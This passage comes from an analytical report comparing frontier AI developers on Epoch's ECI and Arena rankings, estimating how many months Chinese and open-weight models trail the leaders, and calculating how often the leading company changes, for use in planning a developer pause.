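| OpenAI | to 9 June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
| Anthropic | to about 4 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 | about 87 |
| OpenAI | to 9 November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | at most 66 |
| Anthropic | since 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 26 by 5 December |

OpenAI led on 1,014 of the 1,183 days (86%) between the releases of GPT-4 and Fable 5. Anthropic led on 10% and Google on 4%. Extending the count to 5 December 2026 lowers OpenAI's share to about 79% and raises Anthropic's to 17%. Four of OpenAI's runs lasted about six months or more, and no other company's run reached three months, so long stays at the top have mostly been OpenAI's.

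In *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the news site The Decoder drew a different conclusion from Epoch's study. It reported that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus, and concluded that competition has become much fiercer. But 17 is Epoch's count of models. In the September data, the company in first place changed nine times between GPT-4 and Fable 5, and in the eight other cases OpenAI replaced its own model. Half of the 16 completed stays after GPT-4 ended this way. The median stay would also be short if a single company released new models quickly and stayed ahead, so a short median can't show by itself that rivals are catching up.

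Faster progress also shortens stays at the frontier. Epoch AI dates the speed-up in the index to April 2024, weeks after GPT-4 lost first place. Among non-reasoning models, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, less than half the rate since then.

OpenAI's dominance does not seem to depend on its Pro models, which use more computing power for each answer and cost more. Five of the OpenAI models that have held the lead are Pro models. Removing all five from the September data changes none of the nine dates on which the leading company changed, although some margins become tiny. Without GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, the ordinary GPT-5.2 would have taken first place from Gemini 3 Pro on the same day, by a quarter of a point.

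The small margins are a more serious problem, and they mostly affect OpenAI's rivals. Up to June 2026, the largest lead another company's model had over OpenAI's best was 2.8 points, for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 1.2, Fable 5 by 0.8 and Claude 3 Opus by 0.3. If a lead of under three points counts as a possible tie, nobody clearly overtook OpenAI in more than three years. Under that rule, OpenAI's own lead was also often unclear. In February 2025, for instance, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1.

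A milder rule that ignores leads of less than one point removes Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5 from the list of leaders. OpenAI's first run then lasts 464 days, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the run that began in December 2025 lasts 264 days, until Fable 5.1. Epoch's "moderately" fairly describes the effect of stricter rules on how long single models lead, but it understates their effect on companies' runs.

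Fable 5.2 appears to have a clearer lead, with 174 points, eight more than GPT-6 Astra. But the fairer comparison is with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong names as the other model at the top of the ECI.

### Month-end leaders on Arena

Arena's text ranking gives a very different history. DeFi Rate has collected the monthly results on Polymarket and Kalshi since August 2025, and they show who was first at the end of each month. The table takes the company from Polymarket and the model from Kalshi, which didn't always list the winner. The last column shows the ECI's leader on the same date, from the record above.

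| End of | First on Arena | Arena's top model | First on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI (GPT-5) |
| September 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI (GPT-5) |
| October 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI (GPT-5 Pro) |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Google (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| December 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
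| January 2026 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) |
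| July 2026 | Anthropic | not listed on Kalshi | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | not listed on Kalshi | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) |
| October 2026 | Google | not listed on Kalshi | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra), unless a Gemini 4 model scored higher |

The same company led both the ECI and Arena in only four of the 15 months. Three of those four matches depend on Fable 5's tiny margin over GPT-5.5 Pro. If OpenAI's model had been counted as ahead, the leaders would have matched only in November 2025. OpenAI had the top ECI score at 11 month-ends but never led on Arena.

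Models also stay first longer on Arena than on the ECI. Claude Opus 4.6 was first on Arena at five month-ends in a row, although Anthropic had released two models that scored higher on the ECI, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, before the end of May. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on Arena at the end of October 2025, more than six months after o3 had replaced it on the ECI. The median of seven weeks is for the ECI, so a forecaster who applied it to Arena would expect far too many changes of leader.

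Google's lead at six month-ends lasted at least 153 days and Anthropic's at eight lasted at least 214, assuming that nobody else took the lead in the middle of a month. That assumption failed in November 2025, when xAI led for a day.

The lead on Arena rarely changed companies, passing from Google to Anthropic in February 2026 and back to Google in October. In the week of 9 to 15 November, IT之家 listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,526 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,522. Google still had the top three models on 24 November. If it stayed first for the last week of the month, Google led Arena and Anthropic led the ECI at the start of December.

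In September, the leader depended on the measure. Astra was two points ahead on Epoch's ECI, but Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and Anthropic won the month on Arena. Anthropic therefore lost the lead in the first week of September according to Epoch, but on Arena it led until October, when Google overtook it.

### Meta and xAI

No Chinese developer has led on either record. Two American companies outside the leading three came close, fell back, and have partly recovered. The table shows how many ECI points behind the frontier their main models were on the day of release, calculated here from Epoch's September data.

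| Developer | Model | Release | ECI | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | 12.6 |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 122.6 | 5.1 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 11.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 6.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| xAI | Grok 2 | December 2024 | 130.8 | 5.9 |
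| xAI | Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | 5.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 0.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 4.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 149.2 | 9.4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.3 |

Meta was in its strongest position when it released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher, and GPT-4o was 0.2 points lower. An observer that summer could reasonably have counted Meta among the companies likely to lead next. Unusually, anyone could download its model. Seven weeks later OpenAI released o1-mini, a reasoning model. Meta's next flagship, Llama 4 Maverick, was not a reasoning model and trailed the leading model by almost as much as Llama 2 had. Epoch's data then include no new Meta model for a year.

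Meta came back in April 2026 with Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, which was six points behind the frontier. Updates in July and August didn't narrow the gap because the frontier had moved too. Meta did better on other measures, and on 4 September Artificial Analysis ranked it third among developers on the Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

IT之家 reported that by mid-November a newer model, Muse Wonder, was third on Arena with 1,511 points, behind two Gemini models. That put Meta second among companies, though Muse Wonder was only four points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

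xAI has actually been first, but never for long and never on the ECI. An early version of Grok 3 took the top of Arena in February 2025 and lost it within weeks. Grok 4 led the Intelligence Index from its release on 9 July 2025 until GPT-5 arrived on 7 August. On 17 November 2025 xAI announced that Grok 4.1 was first on Arena's text ranking, and the next day Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which passed it. The month-end record shows Google first at the end of October and the end of November, with no trace of xAI.

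Of these claims, the ECI best supports the one for Grok 4. It was only 0.6 points behind o3-pro, far inside the margin of error, so xAI was about level with OpenAI in July 2025. Grok 3 was more than five points behind by the date Epoch uses, and would still be 3.6 points behind o1 if it were dated to February, so Arena's votes and Epoch's benchmarks gave different results for that model.

xAI lost ground after Grok 4. Grok 4.3 Beta scored lower than Grok 4.20 had two months earlier. xAI regained some ground with Grok 4.6 in August 2026, though how much again depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 61 points on 1 September, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and one fewer than Fable 5. On the ECI, it scored 4.9 points below Sol.

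## How many months behind the leader its rivals were

A plan that asks the leading developer to pause for half a year depends on how many months its rivals need to catch up. Analysts measure this in two ways, which can give results months apart for the same two models.

The backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier was at the rival's current level, and the forward-looking gap is the time the rival will need to reach today's frontier. For example, DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, when OpenAI's o1 was the leader. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, o1 scores 142.67 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.72.

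The frontier jumped from 136.64 to 142.67 when o1 replaced o1-mini on 17 December 2024, so it never stood at R1's score of 139.72. R1 was better than o1-mini, then 130 days old, and worse than o1, then 34 days old, so the backward-looking gap was between 1.1 and 4.3 months. Interpolating linearly between the two releases gives 2.7 months.

DeepSeek's first model to score above o1 was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, on 29 September 2025, so the forward-looking gap was 8.3 months. If a near tie counts, the gap was 4.2 months, because an update to R1 in May 2025 came within a point of o1. These figures, and any below without a named source, are calculated here from Epoch's September data.

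People usually report the backward-looking gap because they can calculate it at the time. A pause depends on the forward-looking gap, which is only a forecast until the rival catches up.

A simpler method is to divide the gap in points by the frontier's rate of increase. At the ECI's trend of 14 points a year, R1's deficit of 2.95 points is equivalent to 2.5 months. This method understates the lag of developers far behind, because the frontier rose much more slowly before September 2024.

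### How eight points became four months

On 29 May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones (which outsiders can use only through the developer's service) by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, but at 14 points a year that gap is nearly seven months.

The researchers, whom Bogaart and colleagues name as Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards, measured the gap directly in time instead of converting it from points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. They tested this by refitting the index many times on resampled benchmark scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the refits, so it could pass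 the test even if it was probably the worse of the two.

Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's open-weight model of April 2026, shows how much this matters. In the data for that study it had 151.60 points, against 153.45 for Gemini 3 Pro, 154.19 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 155.89 for GPT-5.3 Codex. Going by the scores alone, the frontier passed K2.6's level when Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, so the gap on 28 May was 6.3 months. If K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro in one refit out of twenty, but not GPT-5.3 Codex, the gap would be counted from 5 February 2026 and would be 3.7 months.

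Epoch says its average would rise to six months if it required the open-weight model to have the higher score. Six is the better figure for most purposes because it roughly agrees with the trend. Epoch estimates that the frontier advances about 15 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18, so a gain of 8 points takes between five and seven and a half months. Four months is closer to the shortest gap that the scores allow. Epoch compares 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

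In an earlier study, from October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average gap at three months and about 7 points. That study covered almost three years and the newer one covers five months, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

### Chinese and American models

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between the countries looks much like the one between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model and counted the time since the leading American model last had the same score or a lower one. It treated scores within a point as equal.

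The 14-month figure is from May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 drew level with GPT-4, and it depends partly on the one-point rule. In the September 2026 data, DeepSeek-V2 is 1.6 points below GPT-4, and no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until September 2024.

The next table gives the forward-looking gap, measured in hindsight, for nine of the American models that led the ECI. This gap is how long each model had been out when a Chinese model first scored higher.

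| American model | Released | First Chinese model to score higher | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 18.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 6.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 9.4 |
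| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | none by 31 August 2026 | | over 5.9 |

Chinese developers took a year and a half to pass GPT-4, and American rivals took most of a year. The Chinese delay fell to about four months with R1, more than doubled by the start of 2026, and then shrank again. The last rows understate the delay, because a model released in spring 2026 can have a number only if a rival has already passed it.

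### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

R1 came closer to the frontier than any earlier Chinese model, and American technology shares fell sharply after its release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, calls it the first really capable open reasoning model. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), open and closed models then stayed about level on Arena for nearly a year.

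DeepSeek had been close on ordinary models too. SemiAnalysis scored DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, at 94.1 on a composite on which GPT-4o got 95.5.

The comparison favors R1 in one respect, because OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 came out. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 7.3 points higher than R1. Measured against that model, DeepSeek was about six months behind, though the version announced in December 2024 may have been weaker.

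Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it debuted in first place on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* summarises his view that the old belief in a gap of six to eight months no longer held.

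On the ECI, the gap was shorter than previously believed but much longer than a few weeks. Kimi K3 scored 157.33, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the leader on its release day. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), reached the same range from a preliminary score. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 found a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of that index, and Kimi K3 is strong at both.

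Moonshot's own choice of tests was even more favorable to Kimi K3. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or long documents.

To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 converted Anthropic's score for its Mythos Preview model to about 161 on Epoch's scale, then extended the trend for Chinese models to see when they would reach it. The projected date was 7 March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The band does not include the uncertainty in the converted score, which ranges from 158 to 166. Still, the difference between a gap of about five months looking back and eleven looking forward is large for anyone planning a pause.

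The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the gap at four months or more, with a best guess of six. He added that AI now progresses more in a month than it used to, so the gap in capability may not shrink even if the gap in months does.

### What government testers found

The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models itself instead of collecting published scores. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, to be about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had made it look level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

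CAISI estimates capability much as Epoch does for the ECI, but from individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. As on Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds, in this case of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds.

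The gap between the models varied by subject, so the individual results are more informative than the total. In mathematics, V4 Pro was at most three points behind GPT-5.5, scoring 97%, 96% and 96% on the three tests against 100%, 96% and 99%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a hard set of cybersecurity challenges, they scored 32% and 71%.

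The newsletter Interconnects objects that a few such tests, including PortBench and a version of ARC-AGI-2 with non-standard scoring, have a huge effect on CAISI's total, and that CAISI and Epoch both run models in a simple set-up instead of the coding tools that developers train them to use. CAISI had already said that it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing results, which addresses the first objection. The simple set-up is used for American models too, so it isn't clear whether it widens or narrows the gap.

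Epoch's data support CAISI's estimate of eight months. V4 Pro has 149.24 points, slightly fewer than GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Epoch's estimate of four months conflicts with CAISI's less than it seems to, because Epoch averaged over the best open-weight models, which did not include V4 Pro, and used the lenient 5% rule.

Gaps are generally longer on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* measures how long open models took to match closed models' scores on 17 benchmarks. They were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six on the public ones, probably because developers train towards the public tests or fail to keep their questions out of the training data. Some of the difference may have other causes. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can degrade them, and OpenAI has had access to most of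 the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks.

The official evidence on Kimi K3 covers only cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, found it well below the best American models but gave no figure in months. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts at writing exploits, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities rather than what customers could do with them.

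UK AISI found that two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, matched on cyber tasks the closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

### The gaps among the American developers

Each entry in this table shows how many points separated a developer's best model from the frontier on 31 August. The number in brackets is how many months had passed since the frontier first reached that model's score.

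| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.0 (2.4) | first | 0.8 (4.3) |
| Anthropic | first | 5.6 (5.0) | first |
| Google | 2.8 (4.7) | 4.2 (4.5) | 5.4 (5.9) |
| xAI | no score yet | 3.1 (4.5) | 6.3 (6.8) |
| Meta | 1.0 (2.4) | 17.0 (11.6) | 7.3 (6.8) |
| Best Chinese developer | 4.7 (17.6) | 5.2 (4.5) | 5.2 (5.9) |

In 2026, OpenAI was less than a point behind the leader, a gap of 20 days by the trend but 4.3 months by the count of months. Its best model was still GPT-5.5 Pro, which had set that score in April. The count partly measures how long a developer has gone without improving, so the trend is the better guide for close rivals.

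By August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were level, and every other developer was at least five points behind. Kimi K3 was 0.2 points ahead of Google's best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 1.2 ahead of xAI's Grok 4.6. These differences are inside the margin of error. On this measure, what people call the gap between the United States and China was a gap between two American companies and the rest of the field. Google has since moved up with the Gemini 4 models it released in the autumn.

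### Whether the gaps have narrowed

Some widely quoted figures are percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It had been 9% in May and 10% to 15% on average over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%.

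| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, open behind closed (Epoch's 5% rule) | 3 months, 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 | slightly wider |
| ECI, time for a Chinese model to pass an American leader | 4.3 months (January 2025), 9.4 (January 2026) | 5.3 months (July 2026) | wider, then narrower |
| Private benchmarks, open behind closed | smallest around January 2025 | 8 to 10 months in 2026 | wider |
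| Cyber tasks, open behind closed (UK AISI) | 6 to 10 months, most of 2025 | 4 to 7 months, 2026 | narrower |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's shortfall | 10% to 15%, previous year | 6%, June 2026 | narrower |
| ECI, first model to tenth | 5.6 points, August 2025 | 5.4 points, August 2026 | unchanged |

Percentages are the weakest of these measures. The shortfall can shrink because the leaders are close to full marks, and a percentage means very little on a scale with no natural zero, such as Arena's ratings. The 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported that the difference between the first and tenth models on Arena had fallen from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. On a rating of about 1,400, 5.4% is 75 points, so the top model would win about 61% of its votes against the tenth.

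Evidence from the autumn points towards wider gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs. Kimi K3 was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index in July. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind on the new version of the index in October, though points on the two versions aren't the same size. By 27 November, Ahmed (2026) had warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

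The figure for Kimi K3 itself is similar on the ECI, where the frontier had reached its level nine months before the start of December. That lag would be shorter if K3.1 Pro scored higher than Kimi K3. The gap has grown more when measured by the time needed to close it. Claude Fable 5.2 has 174 points, about 17 more than Kimi K3, which is over 14 months of progress at 14 points a year. However, the two scores come from different fits of the index.

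## Working out how often the leader changes

A rival a few months behind can take first place with a single release, so a forecaster needs to know how often that happens. Arena has the easiest record to count. DeFi Rate's results from August 2025 to October 2026 cover 15 month-ends, and therefore 14 steps from one month to the next. The leader changed in two of those steps, in February and October 2026. Two divided by 14 is 0.143, so the rate of change of leader was about 14% a month. (This rate, and the other rates and probabilities below, are calculated here from the month-end leaders and ECI scores given earlier.)

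To turn the rate into a forecast, assume for now that it is constant. If r is the monthly rate, a leader gets through n months in a row with a probability of

(1 − r)^n

With r at 2/14, a lead has about a 40% chance of lasting six months and a 16% chance of lasting twelve. The average lead would last seven months (1 ÷ 0.143), and more than half of all leads would end within five months.

The rate surely varies. A lead ends when a rival releases something better, so the risk of losing it is high in a month with two big launches and close to zero in a quiet one. The average is still a reasonable starting estimate for someone who doesn't know the release calendar, provided that rivals keep catching up for the same reasons as before.

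### How far off the 14% could be

Two changes in 14 monthly steps are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95% range runs from 1.8% to 42.8% a month. If the true rate were 1.8%, the chance of two or more changes would be one in forty, and if it were 42.8%, the chance of two or fewer would be the same.

The uncertainty in the rate carries over to the forecast. A leader's chance of an unbroken year is 81% at the low end of the rate and about 0.1% at the high end. Quoting the 16% without this range implies far more certainty than 14 steps can support. Even after ten years of data at the same rate, the range would still run from about 9% to 22%, and the industry would be very different by then.

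A forecaster who must give one number can average over all possible rates, weighting each by how well it fits the record. If the forecaster starts with no preference among rates, the average chance of an unbroken year is again 16%. Over two years it is 5%, twice what the constant 14% gives, because the average includes the possibility that the true rate is low. Uncertainty about the rate therefore matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

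Counting only at month-ends also misses some changes. The lead changed at least four times in the 14 months if we include xAI's single day in first place in November 2025. That doubles the monthly rate to 29% and lowers the chance of a full year without a change to 2%. The month-end count is still more useful for most purposes, because a one-day lead wouldn't be a reason to rewrite a safety plan, but it only shows who was first on 15 particular days.

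### Leading all year, and being first again on the date

The 16% is the chance that no other company is first at any month-end before a forecast comes due. It leaves out cases where a company loses first place in February, wins it back in October and is still first on the final date. Most forecasting questions are only about that date.

A simple model gives the second probability. Suppose k developers are good enough to lead, and whenever the lead changes, each of the others is equally likely to take it. Then the chance that today's leader is first n months from now is

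1/k + (1 − 1/k) × (1 − r × k/(k − 1))^n

The part after the plus sign shrinks over time, so every developer's chance of being first approaches 1/k. With the 14% rate and three developers, today's leader has a 37% chance of being first a year from now, more than double its chance of leading without a break until then. The chance of being first is 51% with two developers and 31% with four.

Real cases are a better test than a formula. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) is one of a series of questions asking who will lead Arena about a year ahead. Each question names the organization that was first shortly before it opened, so the series also shows whether each leader was still first about a year later.

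| First when the question opened | Target date | First on the target date | Same company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 8 May 2024 | 16 May 2025 | Google | no |
| OpenAI, 5 December 2024 | 14 November 2025 | Google | no |
| Google, 21 May 2025 | 22 May 2026 | Anthropic | no |
| Google, 10 November 2025 | 13 November 2026 | Google | yes |

Good Judgment Open closed the December 2024 question with the answer "Google". The other three outcomes are based on rankings from close to the target dates.

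When Good Judgment Open asked who would lead on 16 May 2025, OpenAI was first with GPT-4 Turbo. According to the background note for Good Judgment Open's next question, Google was first on 21 May with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it had released on 6 May. Google had probably already taken the lead by 16 May.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was first at the end of both April and May 2026. Google could have won on 22 May only by overtaking Anthropic and falling behind again within the month. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) also lists the Opus 4.6 models first in March.

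The last of the three outcomes is the most certain. IT之家 reported that Gemini 4 Carbon was first in the weekly ranking for 9 to 15 November 2026, and Google's models held the top three places in Arena's own table of 18 November. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Wonder, was 15 points behind Carbon. Good Judgment Open's rules resolve ties between companies in favor of the higher score.

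One incumbent in four, Google, was first a year later, but it had not led for the whole year. xAI passed it three days after the question opened, and Anthropic was first at eight of the month-ends in between.

The incumbent kept the lead in one of the four questions, but with so small a sample the 95% range for that rate runs from under 1% to 81%. The questions also overlap, so they provide less evidence than four independent ones would. For example, the May 2024 and December 2024 questions both covered the first months of 2025, so a single takeover by Google decided both. At most two of the four questions can be chosen without an overlap, and the incumbent kept the lead in either none or one of them, depending on which two are chosen.

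MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) lists Arena's top five for every July, which allows a second test on slightly different dates. OpenAI was first in 2023 and 2024, Google in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, so the leader was still first a year later in one of three cases. Even in that case, OpenAI lost the lead during the year, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in March 2024, and regained it by July.

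Over four months incumbents did better, as expected. Google was first in late May 2025, and Good Judgment Open resolved its question about 30 September with Google as the answer. Google was also first on 5 February 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro 12 points ahead of xAI's Grok 4.1, when Good Judgment Open posted *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), a question about the ranking on 29 May. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that day, led by the end of the month and was still first at the end of May. The incumbent was still first at the end in one of the two cases, and the constant rate gives a 54% chance of an unbroken four-month lead. The two cases are consistent with that figure but too few to confirm it.

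### The same calculation with other choices

Arena's votes are only one way to decide who is ahead. The table repeats the month-end count with Epoch AI's ECI, with other periods, and by model instead of by developer.

| Measure and unit | Month-ends covered | Changes / steps | Monthly rate | No change in 6 months | No change in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, developer | August 2025 to October 2026 | 2 / 14 | 14% | 40% | 16% |
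| ECI, developer | August 2025 to October 2026 | 4 / 14 | 29% | 13% | 2% |
| ECI, developer | March 2023 to November 2026 | 11 / 44 | 25% | 18% | 3% |
| ECI, developer | February 2024 to November 2026 | 10 / 33 | 30% | 11% | 1% |
| Arena, model | August 2025 to October 2026 | 6 / 14 | 43% | 3% | 0.1% |
| ECI, model | March 2023 to November 2026 | 19 / 44 | 43% | 3% | 0.1% |

(The Arena model count treats the two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 as one. For the three months in which Kalshi didn't list the winning model, the count uses MUFG's ranking of 23 July, led by Claude Fable 5, and 杨's dates for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon.)

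The choice between counting models and counting developers makes the biggest difference. A named model has almost no chance of staying first for a year on either measure, while a developer has a small but real one. The last row includes each time OpenAI replaced its own model at the top of the ECI, but the three developer rows do not.

Over the same 15 month-ends, the leading developer changed twice on Arena and four times on the ECI. The ranges for the two rates overlap heavily (for 4 changes in 14 months, the range is 8% to 58%), so the two records don't prove that the ECI's leader changes more often. But a forecaster who used the Arena rate for a question about the ECI could easily be too confident that the current leader would keep its lead.

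The 25% for the whole ECI record combines two periods with different rates. In the 11 steps from March 2023 to February 2024 the leader changed once, when Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead, and in the next 33 it changed ten times. A rate calculated at the start of 2024 would have been zero. The Arena rate also depends on the period chosen. Google was already first in late May 2025 and in July 2025, so if it also led at the end of June, the count can start three months earlier. That gives two changes in 17 steps, a rate of 12% and a 22% chance of a year without a change of leader.

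The rate also depends on the smallest lead that counts. Ignoring ECI leads of less than one point leaves seven changes in 44 steps, or 16% a month, close to the Arena figure. Requiring a lead of three points leaves at most one change, Claude Fable 5.2's in November 2026, which gives a monthly rate of about 2% and a 76% chance of an unbroken year. The ECI alone can therefore support a forecast of 3% or 76%, depending on how much weight one gives a gap of two points.

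Ties cause a related problem on the Intelligence Index. Before Carbon, Google last held first place in April 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to 字母榜's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). Anyone counting changes has to decide whether a three-way tie means three leaders, none, or whoever led before it. First place can also change quickly, as when it went from Anthropic to Google and back between 28 October and 17 November. Two changes in three weeks would give an absurdly high monthly rate, so it is better not to calculate one from such a short period.

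The ECI record is long enough to repeat the year-ahead test. For 18 of the 33 month-ends from March 2023 to November 2025 (55%), the developer in first place was also first exactly a year later, but it never led at every month-end in between. The longest unbroken run, OpenAI's with GPT-4, covers 11 month-ends.

OpenAI accounts for all 18 of those successes. When it was first, it was first again a year later 69% of the time (18 of 26), while Anthropic and Google never were in seven attempts between them. The formula with three equal developers gives about 34% for the ECI, well below what happened, because it assumes that each rival is equally likely to take the lead, whereas OpenAI usually took it back. OpenAI may not keep doing so, but the record doesn't support assuming that every leader has the same chance of being first again a year later.

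### Which past cases to count

Every rate so far comes from the period since 2023. Using these rates to forecast assumes that the next year will resemble that period, with a handful of American companies releasing new models every few weeks and outsiders scoring them. That assumption is probably right for a forecast of six or twelve months.

The 25% rate from the ECI record may be wrong for a longer period. Going back to 2020 gives a rough idea of how far off it could be. If OpenAI led from GPT-3 until DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021, and Alphabet led from then until GPT-4, the leader changed twice in 34 steps, a rate of 6%. Adding those steps to the ECI record lowers the overall rate to 17%. But the evidence for those years is thin, and the leader may seem to have changed less often only because nobody was measuring.

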